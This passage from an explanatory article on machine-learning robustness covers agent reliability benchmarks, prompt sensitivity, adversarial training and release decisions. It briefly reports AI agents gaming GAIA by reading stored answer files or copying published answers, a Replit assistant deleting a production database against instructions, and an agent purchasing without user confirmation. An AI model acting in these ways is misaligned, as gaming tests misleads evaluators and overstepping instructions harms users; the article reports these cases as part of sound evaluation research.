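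Rabanser and colleagues measure ordinary variation with a score called outcome consistency. They run each task five times, calculate the share of successes p̂, and average (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks. A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. With five runs per task, a consistency of C means that 0.625 × (1 − C) of all pairs of runs of the same task have different outcomes.

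Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, one of the study's two sets of tasks, lists consistencies from 0.58 to 0.84 for the 15 agents. Therefore, in 10% to 26% of pairs of identical runs, depending on the agent, one run succeeded and the other failed. Any effect of rewording has to be measured against this variation between identical runs.

### The experiment by Rabanser and colleagues

The study tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA contains 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, running code and reading files. τ-bench simulates customers who want to book, change or cancel flights. An earlier study had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

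They ran each task five times unchanged and then tested three kinds of change:

- Paraphrases: five reworded versions of each task, with the typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments of real users.
- Interface changes: on τ-bench, for example, `flight_number` became `flightNumber` and 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM.
- Faults: each call to a tool had a probability of 0.2 of triggering a simulated failure, such as a timeout.

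For each kind of change, the robustness score is the accuracy with the change divided by the accuracy without it, capped at 1:

R_prompt = min(Acc_paraphrased / Acc_original, 1)
R_env = min(Acc_changed interface / Acc_original, 1)
R_fault = min(Acc_with faults / Acc_original, 1)

An agent that completes 60% of the original tasks and 48% of the paraphrased ones has a prompt robustness of 0.8. On GAIA, the scores for paraphrases differ clearly from those for the other changes.

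| Change | Lowest of 15 agents | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Interface changes | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paraphrases | 0.66 | 0.82 | 1.00 |

Rabanser and colleagues find it counterintuitive that agents cope with technical failures but not with a rephrased question. The fault test was milder than it sounds, because in the published pseudocode the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times before anything reaches the agent. The three retries have a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three fail in 10.5% of cases (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3), so only about 2% of calls return a fault to the agent. An agent that makes 20 calls per task would receive at least one fault in about 35% of tasks, compared with 99% if every injected fault got through.

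Nine in ten simulated faults were obvious errors, such as a message that the server was overloaded. An agent would receive a truncated, garbled or empty response, which it could mistake for real data, about once in 500 calls. High fault scores are therefore good evidence that agents can handle occasional, clearly labelled errors, but weak evidence that they can handle missing or corrupted data.

The interface changes were also limited, with no new database structures, tool versions or web page layouts. Rabanser and colleagues say a better benchmark should include these. On GAIA, the interface changes also altered the question itself, for instance by putting it in lower case and adding "please" and "thank you". No agent scored below 0.91 on that test, so lower case and polite filler probably do not explain why the paraphrases were difficult.

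The newest models generally did a little better on paraphrases. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 (April 2026) improved on GPT-5.2 (December 2025) by more than most. The table combines the GAIA scores with those in Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

| | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
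| Paraphrases | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Interface changes | 0.89 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.60 |

GPT-5.5 became much more accurate and less sensitive to wording, but hardly more consistent between identical runs. On GAIA, about a quarter of its pairs of identical runs still disagreed. The τ-bench scores are fairly rough, because each of the 26 tasks accounts for almost 4 percentage points. GPT-5.2's score of 0.87 for paraphrases corresponds to a loss of about 8 points, or two tasks.

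Rabanser and colleagues list several other limitations. Their two benchmarks cover few of the tasks that agents perform. For each benchmark they used only one scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and runs its actions, and a different scaffold might give quite different results. Setting the temperature to zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in ordinary use, where a higher setting sometimes gives better accuracy. The choice of measures is also partly subjective.

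According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, agents had been able to read the GAIA answers in a file stored with each task, and many had gone straight to websites that publish the answers. This would have distorted any robustness test, because rewording a question does not affect an agent that copies the answer. The final results come from a version that closes these loopholes. As of late November 2026, the tracker had no results for models released after May.

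### What an accuracy ratio hides

The three robustness scores compare total accuracy, which can stay the same while individual outcomes change. If an agent completes 80 of 100 tasks, and paraphrasing makes it fail 10 of those but complete 10 others, the ratio is 1 even though 20 outcomes changed.

The paraphrases might not have caused those 20 changes. If two identical runs also differ on 20 tasks, the agent is erratic and the wording probably has little effect. If identical runs differ on only 2, the wording accounts for most of the changes. The ratio is 1 in both cases. The difference matters to a customer who gets a refund only when asking in the right words, and to the engineer who has to fix the agent. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs both the flip rate between versions and the flip rate between identical runs.

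Averaging accuracy over five paraphrases of each task hides whether failures depend on the wording. An agent that always fails on one of the five versions of each task and an agent that fails at random on a fifth of all runs both have an accuracy of 80%. Running each paraphrase several times would distinguish the two agents and show which wordings cause failures.

The cap at 1 hides any improvement from paraphrasing. If accuracy rises from 60% to 75% because some paraphrases give away part of the answer, the score is the same as if nothing had changed. A reported score of 1.00 is therefore a reason to check the uncapped number.

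Ratios can also be misleading when the agents differ in accuracy. The least accurate agent on GAIA had the lowest prompt robustness, 0.66, but its accuracy fell only 4 points, from 12.9% to about 8.5%. The agent with the best overall reliability score had a higher prompt robustness, 0.77, but lost 16 points, falling from 68.5% to about 53%. The points lost are more useful than the ratio to a company that wants to know how many more requests will fail.

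### Whether prompt sensitivity is real

Researchers were worried about wording and format well before agents became common. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (2023), Sclar, Choi and colleagues changed only details such as capital letters, separators, spacing and numbering style. They kept the wording the same, so there was little doubt that the versions were equivalent. They used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and gave the models one or five solved examples before each question.

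With ten equivalent formats per task, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst format was typically 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta. GPT-3.5, tested with 320 formats, had a median gap of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Gaps persisted with larger models and additional examples. The format could also change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points in one format, it had a 14% chance of losing by at least 2 points in another.

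Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, replied that much of this sensitivity comes from how researchers mark the answers. A common method for multiple-choice questions, which Sclar and colleagues used for their main results, compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the permitted answers, such as "A" and "B", and counts the most probable one as the model's answer, ignoring what the model writes. If a change of format makes the model more likely to start with "The answer is", those probabilities may no longer reflect the answer it would give. Other marking programs search the text for an exact phrase and reject correct answers that are worded differently.

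Hua and colleagues tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of the instructions for each. They marked the answers first with the usual methods and then with another language model, which received the question, the correct answer and the response, and judged whether the response matched. On a set of school science questions called ARC-Challenge, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under the usual marking, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the language model as judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper also gives a range of 17 points for the judged results, but 12 values with that standard deviation can span at most about 2.5 points, so this is probably a misprint for 1.7.)

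The new marking also made rankings more stable. Among the four open models, the average correlation between rankings from different versions rose from 0.30 to 0.92 on ARC-Challenge. On mathematics problems, where the usual marking program already recognised equivalent formulas, the two methods gave similar results. This supports the argument, because it suggests a careful marking program works as well as a language model.

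Hua and colleagues also had people mark one model's answers to all 12 versions of 50 questions sampled from each benchmark. They largely agreed with the judge. But their marks also show how often individual answers changed between right and wrong.

| Benchmark | Questions with the same mark in all 12 versions |
|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 80% |
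| MATH | 68% |
| NarrativeQA (questions about stories) | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 52% |
| All six | 73% |

For 73% of the questions, no version changed whether the answer was right. Hua and colleagues take this as further evidence that wording matters little. But at least one version did change it for the other 27%, which included almost half of the GPQA questions. People judged correctness, so rigid marking cannot explain these changes. Accuracy barely moved because the changes mostly cancelled out.

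Twelve versions give an answer many chances to change. If Gemma-2 was right about 90% of the time in the ARC-Challenge sample, as it was on the full set, the agreement statistic in the paper implies that results for two randomly chosen versions differed on only about 4% of the questions. Hua and colleagues set the models to always pick the most likely word, which limits variation between identical runs, but they do not report how often the results of such runs differed. Some of the changes may therefore be unrelated to wording.

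Hua and colleagues are probably right that bad scoring caused the largest swings in accuracy, at least on the benchmarks they tested. They did not retest LLaMA-2-13B on the tasks used by Sclar and colleagues, so nobody knows how much of the 76-point gap would remain with better scoring. Sclar and colleagues had also tried matching the start of the model's written answer, which gave even larger gaps, but that method is rigid too. Individual answers can still vary between equivalent inputs, which is a problem for anyone who needs them to be stable.

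The dispute also affects how to read the agent results. On τ-bench, an agent succeeds if the database ends up in the right state, so the phrasing of its replies does not affect its score. GAIA compares short answers with a reference and allows for only some differences in format, so an agent might lose the mark if a casually worded question leads it to answer more casually. Rabanser and colleagues instead attribute the larger drops on GAIA to the range of possible actions. They argue that an agent has few on τ-bench, while on GAIA a slight misreading can lead to a different web search. Both effects may contribute, and having a person mark the failed answers would show how much each does.

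The right marking method depends on how the answer will be used. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are equally good for a human reader, but "It's Paris" is a failure if another program expects a single word, and a lenient judge would mark it correct.

In practice, inputs also vary in ways other than format. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) cites Bogavelli and colleagues' study of business applications, in which changes in format, word order and language lowered scores by up to 40 percentage points. Smaller models were sometimes more consistent than larger ones.

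### Errors in the reasoning steps

Language models often write intermediate steps before they answer, and in many systems some of those steps come from another model or program. An error in a step is a perturbation that arises inside the system, but it does not change the question, so the correct answer stays the same.

Aravindan and Kejriwal tested 13 models on arithmetic problems for schoolchildren. They asked each model to finish a partly worked solution, once from a correct beginning and once from an altered one. They used 100 problems for each of five kinds of alteration.

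| Alteration | Average loss of accuracy (points) | Largest loss | Loss for GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong result in a calculation | 18 | 58 (Ministral 3B) | 7 |
| Different unit, such as seconds for minutes | 9 | 33 (Ministral 3B) | 8 |
| False claim about what the problem's author thinks | 3 | 17 (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0 |
| Missing steps | 2 | 15 (Ministral 3B) | 0 |
| Irrelevant additions | 0.4 | 6 (Ministral 3B) | 0 |

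Small models were by far the most vulnerable to wrong calculations. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 95% to 39%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash lost no accuracy. Aravindan and Kejriwal estimate that a tenfold increase in model size raises the ratio of accuracy with the alteration to accuracy without it by 0.19 for wrong calculations, but by only 0.07 for changed units. These estimates are rough because they had to guess the sizes of the Claude, GPT and Gemini models.

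The marking problem that Hua and colleagues describe also affects the results for changed units. Many of the problems do not specify a unit, so a model that answers 14,400 seconds instead of 4 hours may be correct but marked wrong. Aravindan and Kejriwal themselves advise caution about these results. The test with irrelevant additions may have been too easy, because the padded solution in the published example still contains the final answer, and the model only has to copy it.

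A model can respond to a wrong step in three ways, which *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) illustrates with a problem about apples. Someone has 5 apples and buys 3 more, but a step is altered to give the purchase as 7 and the total as 12. The model may carry the error forward and answer 12. It may point out that the purchase was 3 and correct the total to 8. Or it may ignore the altered step and continue with 8.

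An accuracy score counts a model as robust whether it corrects the error or ignores it. But if the model ignores the altered step, its written reasoning probably did not determine its answer, and a person who checks that reasoning may not be checking what produced the answer. Pan and colleagues would count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure. To apply that standard, a tester has to read what the model writes after the altered step.

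## Reducing sensitivity and what it costs

A system can fail to meet its robustness claim because too much variation reaches it or because it amplifies that variation too much. System B, the hypothetical system with a gain of 200, had an output error of 2.0 in the field, against a limit of 0.1. Its owner could meet the limit by using a sensor 20 times as accurate or by cutting the gain to 10.

Reducing the variation in the input is often the easiest option when the operator controls its source. A blind on the window beside the bracket camera would keep out the changing daylight, and a form with fixed fields would mean a booking agent didn't have to interpret each customer's wording. Averaging 100 sensor readings cuts independent random errors tenfold, but it leaves a constant offset unchanged, and the extra delay can destabilise a feedback loop. These measures do not stop an attacker who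 can choose the input.

If the variation has to stay, engineers can look for an operating point where it has less effect, which suits equipment with adjustable settings. When the sensitivity comes from program code or a network's weights, they usually have to change the design or the training. They can also detect doubtful inputs and pass them to a person or a simpler system, if either can take over in time.

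### Choosing a less sensitive setting

Robust parameter design means looking for settings at which unavoidable variation has little effect. Suppose a machine's output is y = x², and the setting x drifts by up to 0.1 in either direction. If x is set to 2, the output can range from 3.61 to 4.41, about 0.4 either side of the intended 4. If x is set to 0, the same drift changes the output by at most 0.01, because the slope of x² is 2x, which is zero there.

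But the output is now 0 instead of 4, so the designer needs a second adjustable parameter to restore it. With an offset c, so that y = x² + c, setting c to 4 does this without adding any sensitivity to x. With a multiplier k, so that y = kx², the output at x = 0 stays 0 for every k. At any other x, keeping the output at 4 gives a slope of 8/x, so the designer should raise x, not lower it, to reduce sensitivity.

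| Formula | Setting | Largest change in y when x drifts by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x² | x = 2 | 0.41 |
| x² + c | x = 0, c = 4 | 0.01 |
| kx² | x = 0.5, k = 16 | 1.76 |
| kx² | x = 4, k = 0.25 | 0.20 |

The second parameter, c, has to be steady, since any error in it passes straight to the output. The method also works only if x is a setting and not a signal. For example, a thermometer operating at a flat point would not respond to temperature.

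The engineer Genichi Taguchi became known for experiments that varied both a design's settings and the disturbances, to find settings at which the disturbances had little effect. Critics have called his statistical methods inefficient, and the experiments can take a long time. An engineer with a formula or a simulation can search for such settings by computer, but the result depends on how accurate the formula or simulation is.

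### Training against the worst change

A neural network may have millions of weights, which engineers set by training. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss L(x, y; θ), a number that measures how wrong the network's output is for an input x with correct label y. Adversarial training minimises the loss under the worst permitted change:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [max over δ in S of L(x + δ, y; θ)].

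Here S is the set of permitted changes δ. In practice, training repeats these steps:

1. Take a batch of labelled examples.
2. For each example, use a gradient search to find a permitted change that makes the loss as large as possible.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the changed examples, keeping the original labels.

The search has to start afresh with each batch, because the most harmful change depends on the current weights.

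Data augmentation skips the search and trains on typical variants, such as darker or noisier copies of each image. It suits ordinary variation but may do little to protect against the worst case. In the earlier classifier with 10,000 inputs, the worst combination of small changes shifts the score 100 times as far as a typical random one, so training on random copies would barely penalise the weights that cause the larger shift.

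Adversarial training can also be useful data augmentation when data are scarce. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that it improved ordinary accuracy on handwritten digits when the training set was small. With more training data, the benefit shrank, and eventually adversarial training reduced ordinary accuracy.

Another approach limits the Lipschitz constant by design. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, use networks in which no layer can increase the Euclidean distance between two inputs, so the whole network has a constant of at most 1. If the correct label's score leads all the others by more than √2 · ε, no input change of length ε can alter the predicted label. For ε = 0.14, the lead must be more than 0.20. Adversarial training alone gives no such guarantee. Checking the lead takes one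 run of the network, while randomized smoothing usually needs thousands.

### Gains and computing costs

The repeated search makes adversarial training computationally intensive. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025), which compares 1,440 training configurations for image classifiers, uses ten search steps per image and estimates that training therefore takes ten times as much computation. Larger models need even more. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), robust training of one version of CLIP, a model that links images with text, took about 10 hours on one A100 processor. A larger version took about six days on four of them, or 58 times as much processor time.

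Some faster methods use a single search step, but the network may then learn to resist only that step and remain vulnerable to longer searches. *SORA* (2026) warns that many fast methods involve hidden tuning effort because of such instabilities.

The computing needed to make language models robust to attack seems to grow more slowly than the models themselves. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured how much computing it took to hold a strong gradient-guided attack on spam classifiers to a success rate of at most 10%. All 16 training runs achieved this, and accuracy before the attack stayed within 2 percentage points of its starting value. The estimated scaling exponent of 0.60 implies that a model ten times larger needs about four times as much computing. When the researchers trained against a weaker attack that uses random pieces of text, no model reached the target.

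Changes to the training method can improve robustness with fairly small losses in accuracy and training speed. *TASER* (2026) adds a penalty that makes the network's response smoother. Across five kinds of adversarial training, this raised a combined robustness score by 6.3 points on average, lowered ordinary accuracy by 0.5 points and lengthened training by 17–27%. These runs used no data augmentation, so the gain may be smaller with stronger training recipes.

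More training data and larger models also improve robustness. Prach and Lampert found that doubling the training data raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about 5 points. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 vision models on visible changes such as coloured masks, blur and altered artistic style. Error rates on the altered images were 3.2 percentage points lower for models with ten times as much training data, and 13.4 points lower for models ten times as large. The larger models also tended to have more training data, so these numbers do not cleanly separate the two effects.

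### Perturbations not used in training

Training against one perturbation often gives little protection against another. Zimmerli and colleagues trained networks on images partly covered by geometric masks, and the networks then handled new mask shapes but not new colours. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports that networks trained for perturbations of one size did substantially worse at other sizes, and proposes a single network that receives the expected size as an extra input.

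The clearest failure is in malware detection. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) reports that training detectors against a few changes that preserve a program's structure gave no protection against tiny changes to every pixel of the image that represents the program. Training against the tiny pixel changes did not reliably protect against the structure-preserving ones.

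In *A Guide to Robust Generalization*, by contrast, the best configurations on two of six datasets kept accuracy above 80% on clean images and under four kinds of perturbation, although they were trained with only one kind. Whether robustness transfers to other kinds of perturbation therefore depends on the task, so testers have to measure it.

Consistency training applies a similar idea to language models by teaching a model to respond to an altered prompt as it does to the plain one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that training Google's Gemma 3 on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) also reduced its sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts, from a score of 1.00 to 0.42. But training another version against sycophancy worsened its score on a test of frustration from 4.50 to 5.91.

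Adversarial training also does not give a network human judgement. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers matched people's choices about half the time on the images generated for its pairs, but their average had to be 50% because exactly one classifier in each pair could match any given answer. Results from 17 other robust models, which were not used to make the images, are better evidence. These models matched people's choices 67% of the time, while people matched each other 81% of the time.

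### Whether robustness has to reduce accuracy

Developers of robust models rarely report how accurate the same network would be with ordinary training. Bunzel (2026) made this comparison in *VanillaBench* for 186 models from a public ranking, the newest from 2024. The table gives the average loss of accuracy for the 90 models whose ordinary counterpart had exactly the same architecture. CIFAR-100 contains small photographs in 100 classes.

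| Images and permitted change | Average loss of accuracy (points) | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 4.0 | 95.5% | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 levels per colour value | 7.9 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| ImageNet, 4 levels per colour value | 8.5 | 78.8% | 62.1% |
| CIFAR-100, 8 levels per colour value | 14.0 | 75.1% | 44.8% |

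A broader comparison with similar architectures gives an accuracy loss of 17.5 points for CIFAR-100, but that figure is probably too high. For at least one model, Bunzel seems to have used an ordinary network's accuracy on the easier CIFAR-10 as the baseline.

On ImageNet, the robust models labelled 46.7% of attacked images correctly on average. If an ordinary model mislabels every attacked image, the robust models make fewer errors overall only when attackers alter more than about 15% of the images. A company might still accept lower accuracy on unaltered images even if attacks were much rarer, provided attackers target the decisions that matter most.

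Tsipras and colleagues argue that such a loss can be unavoidable, and they construct a task to prove it. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of d weak features is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature is almost useless, but the sign of the average of all the weak features gives the correct label 99.9% of the time.

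An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, so that they indicate the wrong label. The strong feature, at +1 or −1, is hardly affected. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without an attack, while the accuracy of one that averages the weak features falls from 99.9% to 0.1% under attack.

No classifier can avoid this conflict. To be 99% accurate without an attack, a classifier can be wrong on only 1% of inputs. The strong feature is wrong on 5% of inputs, so the classifier must follow the weak features on at least four-fifths of that 5%. After an attack, the 95% of inputs with a correct strong feature look like that 5%, so the classifier follows the weak features at the same rate, but they are now wrong. It gets at most a fifth of these inputs right, which limits its accuracy under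 attack to 19%. In general, a classifier with an error rate of e without an attack has an accuracy of at most 19e under attack. More training data would not raise this limit, because it comes from the task itself.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues reply that real image classes do not overlap in this way. They measured the smallest distance between any two training images with different labels, defining distance as the largest difference in any one pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1.

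| Images | Usual permitted change | Smallest distance between classes |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two rows leave out a few duplicate or very noisy images. In every row, the distance is more than twice the permitted change, so a classifier can be both robust and accurate on these images. The proof uses a classifier that picks the class containing the nearest image. If the classes are at least 2r apart, moving an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its label cannot change.

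This proves that such a classifier exists, but building it for new images would require knowing every image in each class. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks are unusually clean and that the result does not guarantee perfect accuracy on new images. They blame the loss of accuracy on current training methods, because robust networks do much better on training images than on new ones. Adding dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3%. Its accuracy without an attack rose slightly to 84.7%, still well below the 93.8% of an ordinary network.

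Even when a robust classifier exists, learning it may take an impractical amount of data. Prach and Lampert prove this with a task in which the label is an arbitrary function of many features, each +1 or −1, and one extra feature reveals the label but is tiny. An ordinary classifier uses the tiny feature and is always right. But a small change to the input can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the label for each combination of the other features. With 26 of these other features, there are 67 million combinations, and a million examples would give a robust accuracy of less than 51%.

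CIFAR-10 has a milder version of this problem. After Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the images vary most, only about 2% of the variation remained, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% accuracy. A robust network cannot use such faint patterns. For photographs, a shortage of data therefore seems a better explanation than a conflict in the task.

Some of the lost accuracy may not be worth keeping. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) points out that models can gain accuracy on a fixed kind of data by using shortcuts that may later stop working. If the bracket camera stopped relying on the stain on the conveyor belt, it might score lower on the old photographs but work better once someone cleaned the belt.

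### Why smooth fitting needs more parameters

Model size may also limit robustness. In Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, the setting is a model with p adjustable parameters that fits n training examples, each with d input values. Fitting n examples generally takes about n parameters, but the theorem shows that fitting noisy examples smoothly takes about n × d. It makes three assumptions:

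- The labels contain noise, with average variance σ² > 0, that nobody could predict from the inputs.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of groups that do. This means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant has nearly the same value on almost all of them, as happens with high-dimensional normal distributions.
- The parameters have limited size, and small changes to them cause limited changes in the model's output.

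If the model's average squared error on the training data is at most σ² − ε, so that it has fitted some of the noise, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

L ≥ (ε/σ) · √(nd/p),

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. With 10,000 examples and 100 input values, a model with 10,000 parameters has a square-root factor of 10. Reducing it to 1 takes a million parameters.

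The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L. Isoperimetry makes it nearly constant on most inputs, so the probability that it matches n random labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, again ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to have a reasonable chance of matching the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound.

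The model size given by the theorem is necessary but not sufficient for robustness, so a huge model can still be fragile. The theorem also applies only to models that fit the noise, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training before that point could avoid the limit. Their main result concerns squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes later work that extends such results to common classification losses. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022) drop the isoperimetry assumption and prove a weaker bound of about √(n/p), which does not depend on d.

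Bubeck and Sellke speculate that robust ImageNet models need 10–100 billion parameters, while the robust networks of the time had 0.1–1 billion. Their estimate implies that photographs have an effective dimension in the thousands, meaning that they vary in thousands of independent ways. But the paper also cites research that puts this dimension at about 40, in which case 14 million images would need only about 0.6 billion parameters. The theorem therefore gives good reason to expect that robustness needs larger models, but it doesn't reliably predict how large they must be.

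According to *Adversarial Examples*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the AI researcher Paul Christiano guessed in 2018 that adversarial training would probably work with a large enough model and enough data. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI researcher, expected that a powerful search would still find failures.

### Handing doubtful inputs to a fallback

If retraining costs too much or does not cover the right perturbations, engineers can leave the main system unchanged and add a detector for doubtful inputs. Ben Braiek and Khomh (2024), in *Machine Learning Robustness*, describe two signals a detector can use: the model's uncertainty about its prediction and the input's distance from the training data. *USAD* (2026) instead uses a statistical test to detect attacked images, and reports that the test still works on images designed to fool a different network.

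The extra work depends mostly on false alarms. Suppose 1% of the 5,000 brackets inspected each day produce doubtful images, and a detector flags 95% of those and 2% of the rest. An inspector would have to recheck about 147 brackets a day, 99 of them with ordinary images, and the detector would still miss two or three doubtful ones.

Switching to a fallback is itself a conditional step, so a tiny input change can replace one output with another. This does little harm if the fallback is an inspector with time to look. But if a vehicle's main and backup controllers choose different steering angles, an input hovering around the threshold could make the steering jump back and forth. Engineers can reduce this by requiring a clearly better input before the main controller takes over again, and by blending the two commands during the change. They then have to test the whole combination, including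 against attacks on the detector.

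## Deciding whether a system can leave the laboratory

Robustness matters when deciding whether to release a system because it lets a laboratory result carry over to the field. Suppose the inputs to a classifier change in the field in ways that don't alter the correct answers. If these changes flip at most 1% of its decisions, 97% accuracy in the laboratory guarantees at least 96% in the field. If they flip up to 20%, it guarantees only 77%, and someone would have to measure the accuracy again in the field.

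In this sense a system has to be robust before release, but only to the variation it will meet in use. A camera in a sealed cabinet does not need to tolerate daylight. Robustness is also not enough, since a classifier that is right 80% of the time in the laboratory will still be wrong about 20% of the time in the field, even if nothing disturbs it. Other failures have little to do with small changes. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An agent could make either mistake every time, however the user worded the request. Delseny and colleagues treat robustness as one of seven main challenges in certifying machine learning, along with others such as data quality and the difficulty of specifying the task.

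A supplier can also make a system pass a robustness test while making it worse in other ways. Roth and colleagues use the term specification overfitting for cases where a system improves on a chosen measure but gets worse at its main task or at meeting another requirement. They analysed 74 papers that measure an additional property such as robustness or fairness. In 62, the researchers also tried to improve that property, but only 48 papers examined how this affected other measures.

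### The order of the decision

An assessor can reach a decision in five steps:

1. Compare the variation in the field with the variation in the tests.
2. Check each robustness claim against its threshold, using the upper confidence bound instead of the observed failure rate.
3. Work out how many failures the threshold still permits, how serious they would be and who would notice them.
4. Test the whole system under the same changes, including its sensors, operators and fallback.
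5. Choose one of the outcomes below.

| Outcome | When it is suitable |
|---|---|
| Release | Every claim passes over the full range of field conditions, the whole system works, and the remaining failures are tolerable |
| Restricted release | The evidence covers only some conditions, and the operator can keep the system within them |
| Supervised trial | The laboratory cannot reproduce some field conditions, and a person can catch failures before they do harm |
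| Further work | A claim fails, or nobody can enforce the limits or catch the failures |

The comparison with field variation comes first because it takes little effort and can make the other results irrelevant. A supervised trial needs more than a person in the room, because a supervisor with a stop button will usually be too late if the machine can injure someone within half a second of a wrong decision.

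### The camera's test results

The claim for the bracket camera allows at most 1% of decisions to flip when brightness varies by up to 10%. The factory's light meter recorded swings of up to 9%, so the tested range seems to cover conditions at the site. Suppose the testers take 2,000 brackets that the camera accepts at nominal brightness and photograph each one again at a random level within the range. The camera changes its decision on 12 of them, a flip rate of 0.6%. Whether the camera passes depends on how the testers calculate the uncertainty in that rate.

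| Method | True flip rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| Usual approximate interval | 0.26% to 0.94% |
| Exact two-sided interval | 0.31% to 1.05% |
| Exact one-sided bound | At most 0.97% |

The approximate interval extends equally far on both sides of 0.6%, but with only 12 flips the real uncertainty is lopsided, so the interval's upper end is too low. The exact methods use the binomial distribution directly, but they give opposite verdicts. The two-sided interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the one-sided bound allows the full 5% at the upper end. The claim is only about whether the flip rate is too high, so the one-sided bound is the better choice and the camera passes. This result is valid only if the testers chose the bound before seeing the 12 flips, because otherwise they could have chosen the method that gave the verdict they wanted.

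With one more flip, the bound would have been 1.03% and the camera would have failed. Such a narrow result is not surprising even for a fairly good camera, because a camera with a true flip rate of 0.5% has about a 21% chance of producing 13 or more flips in 2,000 pairs.

The limit also applies separately to rejected brackets. A second claim requires the camera to reject at least 99% of brackets with cracks of 0.5 mm or more. Suppose the results are as follows.

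| Requirement | Test | Failures | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted brackets keep their decision | 2,000 pairs | 12 | 0.97% |
| Rejected brackets keep their decision | 600 pairs | 1 | 0.79% |
| The camera rejects cracked brackets | 700 brackets | 2 | 0.90% |

The camera has met all three limits. A camera that violates one of the limits has at most a 5% chance of passing that test, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all three. The testers therefore don't need a stricter confidence level to account for running three tests. Running three tests does make a good camera more likely to be rejected, since it has three chances to fail.

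The next step is to weigh the failures that remain. On a line that makes 5,000 brackets a day, a flip rate of 0.97% would send about 48 sound brackets a day to the inspector, who can recheck them. Missed cracks are worse because those brackets reach customers. If 10 brackets a day are cracked and the camera misses 0.90% of them, customers will receive about 22 cracked brackets in a year of 250 working days. That may be tolerable for brackets that hold up bookshelves, but for handrail brackets the 99% threshold was too low, and the factory should not release the camera even though it passed.

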